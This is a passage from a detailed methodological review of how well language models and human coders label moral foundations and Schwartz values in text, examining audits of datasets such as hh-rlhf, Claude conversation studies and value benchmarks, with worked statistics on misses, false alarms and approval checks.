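BERT's advantage also shrank on unfamiliar text. A BERT classifier trained and tested on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus scored 0.82 for fairness, while one trained on Reddit comments and tested on the tweets scored 0.35. The Reddit-trained classifier found only 23% of the tweets that the coders had marked for fairness. Part of this drop comes from a difference between the codebooks, because the Reddit coders had labelled equality and proportionality separately and the researchers merged the two for the test. But the score for care also fell, from 0.75 to 0.53, even though its definition stayed the same.

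Chen and colleagues found that prompts generalised better to new data than the Mformer classifiers did. The classifiers beat the best prompt on the Twitter, news and Reddit data they had been trained on. On three collections of short moral rules and scenarios that were new to the classifiers, a prompt to GPT-4o-mini did better on all five moral foundations. On a fourth, made up of longer arguments, the classifiers were slightly ahead for loyalty and purity. Several of the researchers had built Mformer, so they had no obvious reason to favour the prompt.

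They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on up to 30,000 of Mformer's training examples. With 50 or 300 examples, it often got worse on new kinds of text. With 30,000, it improved on most values, but the plain prompt was still the best method in 12 of 20 comparisons.

The comparison on new text used AUC, the probability that a labeller gives a text with the value a higher score than a text without it. AUC measures only how well the scores rank texts, so a model with a high AUC may still label far too many or too few texts if its default cut-off is in the wrong place.

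The layout of the prompt mattered more than its length. Earlier studies had asked about one foundation at a time. When Chen and colleagues asked about all five at once, F1 on the Reddit corpus rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for purity. Scores rose by a similar amount when they asked about one foundation at a time but included the model's labels for the other four, so the model seems to use the fact that some values tend to appear together. This helps on average, but a mistake in the care label could also cause one in the fairness label. Definitions, examples and requests for reasoning brought no significant further gain for the moral foundations, though definitions did help with a less familiar framework that treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation.

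### One model, two opposite findings

Two 2025 evaluations by Skórski and Landowska seem to contradict each other. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* reported that LLMs miss most expressions of some values, while *Beyond Human Judgment* reported that LLMs miss far fewer than people do. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the Twitter and Reddit corpora. Their prompts may have differed, but the biggest difference was in the reference labels.

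The earlier study used the "any coder" rule, under which one coder's vote is enough. The later one replaced this rule with a statistical model of the annotators' errors. In that model, every text has a true label that nobody observes, and each annotator has a personal rate of misses and false alarms. A program estimates those rates, the prevalence of the value and the true labels together, by looking for the combination that best explains all the votes. For a single text:

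probability that the value is present ∝ prevalence × the chance of each annotator's vote if it is present

The program multiplies the chances for all the annotators, first assuming the value is present and then assuming it is absent, and scales the two results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a value appears in 20% of texts, and three coders each notice it half the time and wrongly see it in 5% of the other texts. The second column of the table below gives the probability that the value is present, given their votes. Skórski and Landowska also treated the LLM as an annotator. The last two columns add an LLM that misses the value in 10% of the texts that contain it and wrongly flags it in 15% of the others.

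| Coders who marked the value | Coders only | LLM marks it too | LLM doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 4% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 1 of 3 | 41% | 81% | 8% |
| 2 of 3 | 93% | 99% | 61% |
| 3 of 3 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97% |

The "any coder" rule treats every text in the second row as a positive, and the LLM is charged with a miss whenever it leaves one unlabelled. Under the statistical model, the same text has only an 8% chance of expressing the value, so hardly any miss is recorded. Claude Sonnet 4's miss rates changed accordingly:

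| Value | Twitter, any coder | Twitter, error model | Reddit, any coder | Reddit, error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 25% | 7% | 32% | 5% |
| Fairness | 32% | 9% | 49% | 12% |
| Loyalty | 68% | 20% | 54% | 9% |
| Authority | 58% | 15% | 57% | 17% |
| Purity | 65% | 8% | 70% | 8% |

The first set of figures probably overstates the LLM's true miss rate, because a label that only one coder assigned may be that coder's mistake. The second probably understates it, because the LLM's own votes help to decide the disputed texts on which it is then graded. This second problem is worst in the later study's third dataset, which has 73,001 human annotations for 54,867 news passages, or about 1.3 per passage. The LLM therefore supplied over 40% of the votes on a typical passage. The statistical model also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently, so if several people misread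 a text in the same way, their agreement counts as strong evidence that they are right.

The earlier study also seems to have given fine-tuned classifiers an advantage. The classifiers' published miss rates and recall figures don't always add up to 100%, which suggests that the study used different cut-offs for different measures. The LLMs answered only "true" or "false", so they had a single cut-off.

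### Misses against false alarms

In the later evaluation, which also covered DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, the models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. The Reddit ranking included only six human annotators. The models did worse at deciding whether tweets and Reddit comments had any moral content. On the Reddit comments, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the bottom at this task, with accuracies of 68% and 62% against a human average of 75%.

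Averaged over all values and datasets, the models missed 19.4% of cases and people missed 52.7%. The models gave false alarms on 16.1% of the texts without the value, compared with 10.1% for people. This difference, which Skórski and Landowska call a slight increase, can matter a lot when a value is uncommon. For care in tweets, Claude Sonnet 4 had an estimated miss rate of 7.2% and a false-alarm rate of 35.8%, compared with 50.3% and 6.9% for the average coder. At those rates, if 20% of tweets express care, only 39% of Claude's care labels are correct, compared with 64% of the average coder's.

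The tendency to label care freely doesn't depend on the statistical model. In the earlier study, Claude marked care in 34% of the tweets where no coder had marked it.

Skórski and Landowska argue that people, rather than the models, overlook moral content. They had an independent expert review posts where the models found much more of it than the coders did, and the expert sided with the models in most cases. In one example, a Reddit comment calls a therapist's conduct "immoral and extremely disrespectful". They report that no coder detected moral language in it, while Claude marked all five moral foundations, including purity on the ground that confidentiality is sacred.

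The word "immoral" fits the Reddit codebook's "thin morality" label, which covers general condemnation. In their earlier paper, Skórski and Landowska treated comments with that label as having no moral foundation. If they did so again, some of the coders' supposed misses may instead be correct uses of a rule that was not in the model's prompt.

### Fourteen political science studies

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, ask whether an LLM's agreement with people differs from people's agreement with each other, which avoids having to choose a reference label. They took 14 published political science studies, chose one yes-or-no question from each, and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers, all doctoral students, and thirteen LLMs then labelled the texts with the same codebooks.

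The researchers split the studies in half by how well the three people agreed. Twelve of the models fell within the ranges shown here, and the oldest, Mistral 7B, did worse.

| | Easier seven studies | Harder seven studies |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between LLMs and people | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| LLM agreement with one person where the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
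| LLM agreement with one person where the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |

The models had trouble with the same texts as the human coders. The question closest to value labelling was whether a sentence in a party manifesto uses moral rhetoric. The three human coders had 85% raw agreement on this question, but their alpha was 0.46.

Five specialists with doctorates labelled 40 texts from two of the studies, 20 on which the LLMs agreed most and 20 on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second, which is little better than the 50% expected from random yes-or-no answers. The percentages are rough because the groups were small, but the drop is large.

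Better instructions helped people and models. For a question about whether officials were discussing an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and explicit rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with those coders. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complicated for them. Chen and colleagues had found that definitions brought little gain for the moral foundations, but these are well known, and models have probably learned about them in training. A concept that a research team defines for its own purposes needs more explanation.

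These people did not have a practice round or discuss difficult cases, as trained coders usually do, so a trained team might have agreed more with each other than the models did with them. The researchers also drafted most of the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, which may have produced wording that suits language models. To address this, they included three more datasets with codebooks written by others. On a task about nostalgia in political texts, the original coders had an alpha of 0.56 with each other, and GPT-5.5 had 0.54 with them.

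### What a match with people proves

If an LLM agrees with coders as well as they agree with each other, a team can replace one coder with the LLM without much changing the team's agreement figures. The replacement is useful only when the existing coders' labels are good enough, and the human alpha of 0.46 on moral rhetoric is well below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.667.

The result also depends on whether the model is compared with individual people or with their average. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly 5,211 social media posts expressed each of the 19 refined Schwartz values. The raters agreed little with each other, and a standard GPT model agreed with them even less. But *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), which used 4,503 of these posts, found that its own LLM labeller came closer to the average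 rating than a single rater did, with a typical error of 1.45 points compared with 1.74.

The prompts and models may explain part of the difference, and so may averaging, which removes the quirks of individual raters. Even a program that gave every post the same middling score would match the consensus more closely than the typical rater if people's ratings of one post varied more than the average ratings of different posts. A small error against a consensus therefore needs to be compared with a simple baseline like this.

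Two annotators can also reach the same answer for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) asked people and models for an ethical judgment and the principles behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the judgments. The average overlap in the commonsense principles they selected was 0.42 between two people, 0.69 between two of these models, and only 0.35 between a person and a model, where 1 means identical selections. A value label identifies the value a text appeals to, so it is closer to a principle than to a judgment. High agreement on whether an AI response is acceptable is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify which value makes it acceptable.

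### Universalism read as benevolence

An overall agreement figure also doesn't show which values a model confuses. Chetvergov and colleagues had twenty models rank the three values that best fitted each of 1,000 Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. The models' first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and one of their three choices matched it 89.2%. When the first choice was wrong, it was next to the reference label on Schwartz's circle of values in 50.9% of cases. If each model had made the same number of errors and used each wrong label as often as it did, but assigned those labels to texts at random, the figure would have been 24.4%.

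Several of the confusions ran almost entirely in one direction:

| Reference label | Models' first choice | How often | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

The boundary between stimulation and hedonism is blurred, and models mistook each for the other. They also tended to reduce universalism's concern for everyone to kindness between individuals. For example, they might interpret a demand that all children have access to a doctor as a story about helping sick children. The models found fewer than half of the universalism texts, but 83% of their universalism labels were correct.

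Models varied widely in how often they confused each pair of values. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. Another usually labelled hedonism texts as stimulation, while a third usually labelled stimulation texts as hedonism. Mistakes were hardly more alike within a model family than between families, so a team can't predict a new model's mistakes from its predecessor's.

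The confusions had a smaller effect on aggregated profiles. When Chetvergov and colleagues grouped the ten values into Schwartz's four broad orientations, the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points relative to the reference, and understated conservation by 3.0 and self-transcendence by 1.8. But universalism and benevolence both belong to self-transcendence, so the grouping hides the most common confusion in the table. Universalism made up 10% of the texts but only 5.8% of the models' labels. Every value was equally common in this test, so the shift toward benevolence would be larger in a dataset about climate policy or human rights, where universalism is common.

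The way the texts were chosen probably made the test too easy. Two other models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, first labelled 43,165 candidates and agreed on a value for about a third of them. The researchers kept the highest-scoring of these for each value and used the agreed label as the reference. Texts that confuse language models were therefore likely to be excluded. Two people then labelled each selected text. At least one chose the reference label for 95% of the texts, and both did for 61%.

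Other parts of the design made the test harder. The models had no definitions of the values, and "universalism" is not an obvious name for concern about nature or strangers. Picking one main value was hard for people too, and the two people who read each text agreed only 62.4% of the time. Individual people matched the reference 78.1% of the time, better than the average model but worse than the best one, Gemma-4-26B, at 85.9%. Since the reference came from models, Gemma's lead doesn't show that it understands values better than people do.

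### Six experts and twelve interviews

Longer texts don't necessarily make values easier to identify. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) studied 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, worries and family lives. Six experts, including anthropologists and economists, read English translations and picked out the most prominent Schwartz values in each. Agreement between the experts, measured by alpha, was 0.389. Interviewees rarely named their values, so the experts had to infer them from comments about money, work and children.

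The researchers took the experts' three most common choices as the reference for each interview. They also compared each expert with the other five, to estimate the best score a model could reasonably reach. The experts averaged an F1 of 58 out of 100. Qwen3, the best of four open models, averaged 57, and the weakest, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 25. The models were much worse at ranking the three values by importance. On a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking, Qwen3 scored 37 and the experts 52. Twelve interviews are too few to distinguish Qwen3 from the experts, whose own scores varied by more than 20 points.

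All four models chose security more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the models may have detected something the experts missed, or that training may have biased them toward security. Chetvergov and colleagues' results fit the bias explanation, since the models they tested also tended to label conformity as security, but they used different texts and mostly different models.

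### Errors that models share

A team can have several models vote on each label. In the interview study, combining three models raised F1 by 8 to 10 points over the average single model. As with human coders, voting works best when errors are independent. If three models are each wrong on 20% of texts, the majority is wrong on about 10% when their errors are independent, but on 20% when they are all wrong on the same texts. Voting also doesn't correct a bias that all the models share, such as a bias towards security.

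Disagreement between models is a better guide to disagreement between experts than variation within one model. It helped Nakamura and colleagues find the texts that their specialists disagreed about. In the interview study, Kostina and colleagues tested whether each model varied most across prompts on the values that the experts disagreed about. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen3 and lower for the other models.

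Agreement between leading models also varies with the task. Haman built a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic posts about academic research, sorted into five categories such as praise and sarcasm, and kept only labels on which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all agreed. The best low-cost models matched those labels 97% to 99% of the time. Haman checked every label but notes that the results apply to clear cases. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), three newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorted about 14,000 short names of values into six moral foundations, with ambiguous names left in. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63, so the models often disagreed about which foundation a value belongs to, even though there was no context to misread.

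### Prompts and model versions

Small changes in wording can change a label. Kostina and colleagues gave each model eight combinations of prompt and input, some with a summary of the person's background and some with the interview split into parts. Treating the combinations as separate coders gave an alpha of 0.55 for Qwen3, 0.54 for Llama, 0.39 for Mistral and 0.13 for DeepSeek. Testing only one prompt would miss this variation. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, most models were more sensitive to the prompt on texts that people also disagreed about, so a label that changes when the prompt is reworded is worth rechecking.

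Haman's review of earlier work describes similar problems. Repeated runs with the same prompt sometimes fell below the usual standards of reliability. Labelling many texts in one request or changing their order can also change the results, and this affects cheaper models more than stronger ones.

Companies that sell access to models online also update them regularly. A team that measured agreement in March and labels its dataset in September may be using a different model under the same name, and would have to repeat the check. Downloading an open model avoids this problem because the downloaded copy doesn't change. This need not reduce accuracy, since Nakamura and colleagues found that recent medium and large open models agreed with people about as well as the leading commercial ones.

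## What evidence stands behind published value labels?

The comparisons so far come from studies designed to test labelling methods. People who use a published set of value labels usually have only the check that its makers ran, often on a few dozen or a few hundred items. The strength of this evidence depends on who did the checking, how many items they read, whether they labelled them before seeing the program's answer, and whether they could report a value the program had missed.

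### Six cases of justice

Obi and colleagues published one of the earliest audits of the values in preference data. They hand-coded 6,501 items from hh-rlhf, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful and harmless of two AI responses. They assigned each item one of seven values, then trained a classifier on 80% of the items and tested it on the rest.

| Value | Share of hand-coded items | Classifier's F1 |
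|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% | 0.83 |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% | 0.82 |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% | 0.81 |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% | 0.81 |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% | 0.63 |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% | 0.65 |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% | 0.88 |

The coders were the five researchers on the project, who came from India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States. After several rounds of practice and discussion, all five independently coded the same 200 items and reached an alpha of 0.85.

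The five coders' alpha of 0.85 is above Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80, but it mostly reflects the two largest categories, which hold two-thirds of the items. Justice has a prevalence of 3.1%, so 200 items would contain about six cases of it. If every pair of coders had disagreed on all six and agreed on the other 194, observed disagreement would be 3%. Expected disagreement, given the shares of the seven values, is about 75%, so alpha would still be 0.96. An alpha of 0.85 therefore can't show that the coders recognised justice in the same way, and Obi and colleagues don't report a separate alpha for each value.

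In the main round, each coder labeled an assigned share of the items, so most of the 6,501 labels probably started as one person's judgment. The team met regularly to compare codes, work in pairs and settle doubts.

The classifier scores much lower on empathy and well-being than on the other values. Overlap between the two categories is a likelier cause than the shortage of examples that Obi and colleagues blame, because justice had about half as many examples as either and got the best score. The codebook lists mental health under well-being, yet in the published example of empathy, a user asks for help with anxiety around other people. The published examples of justice, which involve buying a slave and hitting a dog, are much easier to tell apart from examples of other values.

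The F1 of 0.88 for justice is based on only about 40 justice cases in the test set, and it doesn't fit well with the classifier's results on the full dataset. The coders found justice in 3.1% of a random sample, give or take 0.4 points, but the classifier assigned it to only 1.76% of the full dataset. An F1 of 0.88 requires a classifier to use a label at least 79% as often as the coders do, which here would be about 2.5%. Either the classifier missed a larger share of justice cases in the full dataset than in the test, or the hand-coded sample contained unusually many.

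After classification, Obi and colleagues reviewed 500 of the results and judged 84% correct. They don't report who did the review, which texts it covered, or whether the reviewers saw the classifier's label first. If the 500 were a random sample of hh-rlhf, about nine of them had a justice label. Because each text has exactly one label, a review like this can catch some missed values as wrong labels, but not a second value in the same text. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that preferences often contain several values and that coders had to pick the dominant one subjectively.

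### One dataset coded, three classified

All the hand-coded items came from hh-rlhf, but the researchers also ran the classifier on WebGPT Comparisons, which has 19,578 questions and answers from a model that could search the web, and on a set of 52,002 instructions with answers by GPT-4. The classifier assigned wisdom and knowledge to 78% of WebGPT Comparisons and 67% of the GPT-4 set. It assigned justice to 0.04% (about 8 items) and 0.17% (about 88 items), respectively.

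Those tiny shares could mean that the datasets contain almost nothing about justice. They could also mean that the classifier misses justice in text unlike its training data, just as a classifier trained on Reddit comments found only 23% of the fairness labels in a set of tweets. Hand-coding a few hundred items from each dataset would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

The results for these datasets also don't describe anyone's preferences. For WebGPT, the researchers classified each question with the first of its two answers, whether or not people had preferred that answer. The GPT-4 set has only one answer per instruction, so there is no other answer to compare it with.

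### Chosen and rejected responses look alike

In hh-rlhf itself, the researchers classified the chosen and rejected responses separately, and the results were almost identical:

| Value | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

Across 169,352 pairs, the gap for wisdom and knowledge is about 220 items. If the labels described what annotators preferred, such a small gap would mean that people choosing between AI responses hardly care which values those responses express. A simpler explanation is that the labels mostly describe the topic.

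Both versions of an item in hh-rlhf contain the whole conversation and differ only in the assistant's last reply. The classifier reads at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 100 English words. Such classifiers normally keep the beginning of a text and drop the rest, so in a long conversation the classifier may never reach the reply that people were judging. It would then read the same text for both versions and give them the same label.

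The coding scheme has a similar effect even in short conversations. A request for the nearest place to get a flu shot is labeled information seeking, and a question about which branch of the military is largest is labeled wisdom and knowledge, regardless of how good the answer is. When one user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, the chosen response suggests redefining the word "woman". Obi and colleagues cite this as unethical content that an audit should catch, but they label it civility and tolerance. The label means that the conversation is about civility, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the response was civil.

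Chosen and rejected responses can have the same label totals even when the labels differ within every pair. Suppose that the chosen response expresses duty and the rejected one empathy in 1,000 pairs, and the reverse is true in another 1,000. Chosen and rejected responses would then each have 1,000 duty labels and 1,000 empathy labels. To see whether a value influences choices, researchers need to count how often it is on the chosen side in pairs with two different labels. Obi and colleagues have released the labels for both chosen and rejected responses, so anyone can do this.

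Chosen and rejected responses are also nearly equal on other measurements. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and about 72% to 73% of both were refusals. Toxicity and tone hardly differed either. The paper concludes that no single feature explains what people prefer. Some choices may also be close to arbitrary, and even a perfect value label can't explain those. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

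The finding that justice is rare in hh-rlhf may well be right about what users and assistants discuss. It is much weaker evidence about what a model learns from the pairs, because by these labels the training favours justice no more than it discourages it.

### Eighty conversations for 3,307 values

Huang and colleagues studied real conversations rather than a training set. From 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude in one week of February 2025, they kept the 308,210 that a language model judged to be subjective. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in each one. It attributed about four values to the assistant per conversation, and 3,307 different values overall.

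Six reviewers checked the method on 80 conversations. They first had to think of the values they would have named, then judge whether Claude's list covered them and whether its reasoning read too much or too little into the text. They accepted the values Claude listed for the assistant in 79 conversations (98.8%), the values it listed for the user in 75, and its label for how the assistant had responded to the user's values, such as support or resistance, in 72.

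Asking about coverage is a strength because it let reviewers report missed values. But they could see Claude's list while deciding what they would have written, and nobody recorded their own lists for comparison. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the reviewers agreed with each other, and they call this a limitation. With one rejection in 80, the 95% interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 93% to nearly 100%.

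To protect privacy, no person read the 308,210 conversations. The reviewers instead used 80 that users had submitted as feedback. These weren't a random sample of the larger set, and people may send feedback mostly when a response is unusually good or bad.

The check provides no evidence for most individual values. The reviewers saw 80 conversations with four values each, or about 320 labels, so they saw fewer than a tenth of the 3,307 values even if none appeared twice. Three-quarters of the values occur in less than 0.04% of conversations, which gives each of them at most about a 3% chance of appearing in a sample of 80. The study also reports undesirable values such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of them in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 each. These labels are useful leads for a safety team because someone will investigate them, but they are untested as estimates of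 how often Claude expresses amorality.

Huang and colleagues report two problems that the reviewers ran into. The first is that AI assistants are helpful and polite by default, so it is hard to say when helpfulness deserves a label. They kept such labels because these values make up much of what the assistant expresses. "Helpfulness" is the most common value in the study, at 23.4% of conversations, but Claude was presumably trying to help in most of the others too. A reviewer would probably accept a list of values with or without it, so the 98.8% is weak evidence that 23.4% is the right figure.

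One of their published examples, from a public collection of chats, shows that a model can assign these labels on little evidence. A user asks an assistant to shorten the titles of two products, plastic chillies and an artificial pudding cake. The model labels the assistant's values as helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. Each label is defensible, but together they indicate only that the assistant did what the user asked. A stricter prompt, which counted only values the assistant stated outright, produced no labels.

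The second problem is content that the user requests. If a user asks for a prayer and the assistant writes one, "religious devotion" guides the text, but it is doubtful that the assistant holds that value. Reviewers found it hardest to separate the values guiding the text from the assistant's own in real-world material such as marketing copy. The model also tended to record strong support for the user's values whenever the task was persuasive writing.

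The figures for users' values depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. With a prompt for values that users stated explicitly, Claude found some in 45.1% of conversations. With a prompt about how the assistant had responded to values that the user "expresses or strongly implies", the figure was 64.3%. Neither figure is wrong, but anyone who quotes one needs to say which definition it uses.

### Approving a label and choosing one

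In many checks, people see the program's label and decide whether it fits. Several labels can fit the same text, so this check is easier to pass than blind coding, in which people choose a label themselves without seeing the program's.

Suppose a program labels 100 responses. In 60 of them only one value fits, and the program finds it in 50. In the other 40, care and fairness fit equally well, and the program picks one of the two. People who see the labels will approve 90% of them, the 50 correct ones plus the 40 where either value fits. Blind coders who have to pick one value will match the program on the same 50 but on only about half of the other 40, so they will agree with about 70% of those same labels.

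Neither figure is the true accuracy. If any defensible label will do, 90% is the better answer, because the blind check counts some reasonable choices as errors. But the approval rate doesn't help researchers count how often care and fairness occur, since the program could label all 40 ambiguous responses as care or all 40 as fairness and score 90% either way. The blind figure can also be compared with human agreement. Two blind coders would match on 60 + 20, or 80%, which is ten points above the program's 70%. The approval rate has no such comparison unless the researchers also measure how often people approve a label that is wrong but plausible.

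Approval checks are even weaker when a text can have several labels. If every response expresses both care and fairness but the program labels only care, people judging the displayed labels will approve all of them, even though the program missed half the values present. The approval rate therefore measures precision but not recall. The displayed label can also sway the reader, as in any check of face validity.

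### Dilemmas with two buttons

*The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) relied on an approval check. Its dataset has 3,302 moral dilemmas, each with five steps of rising stakes and a choice between two actions at each step. The values attached to the actions a model chooses are supposed to show its priorities. Three language models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-Plus) labelled all 33,020 actions, once with six moral foundations and once with Schwartz's ten values. A label became final if two of the three models agreed on it, and people decided the rest.

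Twelve graduate students checked the labels on 120 of the dilemmas, half for each framework, with three students per dilemma. They approved 80.3% of the moral foundation labels and 83.5% of the Schwartz labels. The students saw each label before judging it and had no option to suggest a better one. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the three students agreed. The paper's ethics statement says that the researchers performed no human annotation, which is odd given this check.

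The questionnaire's design probably raised the approval rate. Under the instructions, students had to judge whether the label was the most appropriate of the ten values, but the two buttons only let them answer whether the action aligned with it. In a published screenshot, someone keeps a sandwich instead of giving it to a hungry person, and the buttons read "This behavior aligns with self" and "This behavior does not align with self". "Self" was short for self-direction, but a student could easily approve the label because keeping the sandwich is selfish. The same student might have picked hedonism or security if asked to choose from Schwartz's list.

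The two actions in a dilemma must have different values, so when both serve care, as in a choice between two people who need help, one action has to get a second-best label. The instructions also let the models judge an action by its motive or its impact, which can reflect different values.

The three models often assigned different labels. GPT-4o-mini assigned conformity to 5,402 actions and DeepSeek-V3 to 3,679. Wu and colleagues report that all three models gave different labels in only about forty cases, but their worked example of ten labels contains two such cases. In another of the ten, two models chose care but the final label was liberty. All ten final labels match GPT-4o-mini's. This is a reason to recompute the majority labels before using them, although one example can't show that the whole dataset has this problem.

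### A judge that prefers to miss values

ValueJudge comes closer to a blind test. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen built it for *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) to test whether a model's advice matches its stated values. One language model first lists which of Schwartz's ten values are present in a text. A second then marks whether the advice supports, opposes or is neutral toward each of those values.

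Two people labelled a set of texts together to produce a reference, and ValueJudge reached a kappa of about 0.62 against it. The researchers call this substantial agreement, which fits Landis and Koch's scale, but it is below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.667. In a separate test of the same kind of task, two people working independently reached a kappa of 0.81. The two tests used different texts and references, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that ValueJudge agreed with people noticeably less than a second person would have.

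The comparison with ValueJudge covered 240 texts according to the main text but 160 according to the appendix. The two annotators' agreement on which values are present also differs, at 0.75 in the main text and 0.81 in the appendix. Rakshit and colleagues describe the human labelling before the comparison, which suggests that the annotators worked blind, though they don't state it. They also revised the definitions of the values after repeated comparisons between the annotators and ValueJudge. If any texts from those rounds were in the final test, the kappa of 0.62 is too high.

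Because the reference covers all ten values for every text, this check can reveal missed values, but a single kappa doesn't show how many there were because it combines misses with false labels and wrong stances. Misses are probably common, since the prompt instructs ValueJudge to prefer precision over recall and to leave out any value it is less than 80% sure about. That may be sensible, because language models tend to assign care and similar values freely. But if ValueJudge misses a value in a final answer, that value will look like one the model considered and then dropped, and the study treats dropped values as a finding.

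Rakshit and colleagues also ran a blind test of their main result. Annotators saw a target set of values and two anonymous responses, and chose the response that fitted the target better. They chose the response that the researchers' system had revised in 57% to 72% of comparisons, not counting ties. This supports the claim that the revisions helped, but it doesn't test individual labels, because people can tell which of two responses is more cautious without agreeing on whether either one expresses security.

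The study's 4,941 scenarios have value labels too. GPT-4o rewrote each original scenario several times, bringing out a different value each time. Two annotators checked 202 of the rewrites, and their kappa on whether the text suited its intended value was 0.53. The paper reports an average kappa of 0.60 over all its quality criteria, but the three kappas it lists average 0.38.

Rakshit and colleagues took some of their original scenarios from AIRiskDilemmas, a set of dilemmas for testing which values AI models put first. They rewrote and relabelled the scenarios, so their checks are not evidence for the labels in AIRiskDilemmas itself. Obi and colleagues cite ValuePrism, a dataset meant to help AI systems take several values into account, but citing a dataset doesn't test its labels. Anyone who reuses either dataset needs evidence about the original labels.

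### Checking something other than the labels

A paper can report a careful human check that is unrelated to its value labels. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) collected 114,745 pairs of prompts about controversies described on Wikipedia. The prompts in each pair ask a model to defend opposite sides of a controversy. A language model then judges whether the two answers are consistent.

The researchers compared this judge with 200 human annotations, using answers written to be clearly consistent, clearly inconsistent or refusals. On a scale from 0 to 100, people gave the consistent pairs 99 and the judge gave them 82. People gave the inconsistent pairs 3 and the judge gave them 8. The judge can evidently tell the two apart, at least in clear cases, but it understates the difference.

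The value labels come from a separate process that the 200 annotations don't cover. Language models extracted more than 34,000 values from 22,950 of the prompts, and a program grouped them into 1,000. For a prompt that defends sweatshops, the labels include "utilitarianism" and "labor devaluation". Someone who holds that view would more likely name economic development, so "labor devaluation" reflects a critic's opinion of the argument. A reviewer who shares that opinion might approve the label without noticing this.

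These doubts affect the list of values that Gupta and colleagues use to describe what their dataset covers, such as "prioritizing accountability," which is listed for 8.8% of prompts. The benchmark's main scores are unaffected because they measure only whether a model's two answers are consistent.

### Word counts in training data

Word counts were still the most popular way to detect moral foundations in text in 2023, according to *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*. Few audits of alignment data seem to use them. One appears in an appendix to *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (2024). The researchers counted words for each moral foundation in the two public datasets used to fine-tune the Zephyr model. "Care" and "caring" were the most frequent.

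They suggest this explains why models such as Falcon mention care so often. But the counts come from Zephyr's training data, so the explanation holds only if Falcon learned from similar text. The counts may also include phrases such as "health care" and "take care".

A longer word list would have trouble with refusals. The Mformer study describes a 140-word post that a dictionary labelled "authority" because it contained the word "refuse" once. In a dataset where many responses decline a request, that one dictionary entry could make authority look like a leading value.

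### The checks side by side

| Labels | Who checked | Items | Blind? | Could missed values be found? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obi and colleagues, hand-coded | the five researchers | 200 | yes | main value only | alpha 0.85 |
| Obi and colleagues, classifier | not reported | 500 | not reported | main value only | 84% correct |
| Huang and colleagues | six reviewers | 80 conversations | no | yes, reviewers judged coverage | 98.8% accepted |
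| Wu and colleagues | 12 graduate students | 120 dilemmas | no | no | 80.3% and 83.5% approved |
| Rakshit and colleagues, ValueJudge | two annotators | 160 or 240 texts | probably | yes, but not reported separately | kappa 0.62 |
| Gupta and colleagues | human annotators | 200 | not applicable | no, the check covered consistency and refusals | no figure for value labels |

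## What do labelling errors do to alignment results?

The damage from labelling errors depends on how common a value is and on whether the labeller makes the same errors on everything a team compares. A labeller that is right about 95% of the time can still badly misrepresent a dataset.

### Rare values look common

Correct labels and false ones both add to the share of texts that carry a label:

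observed share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

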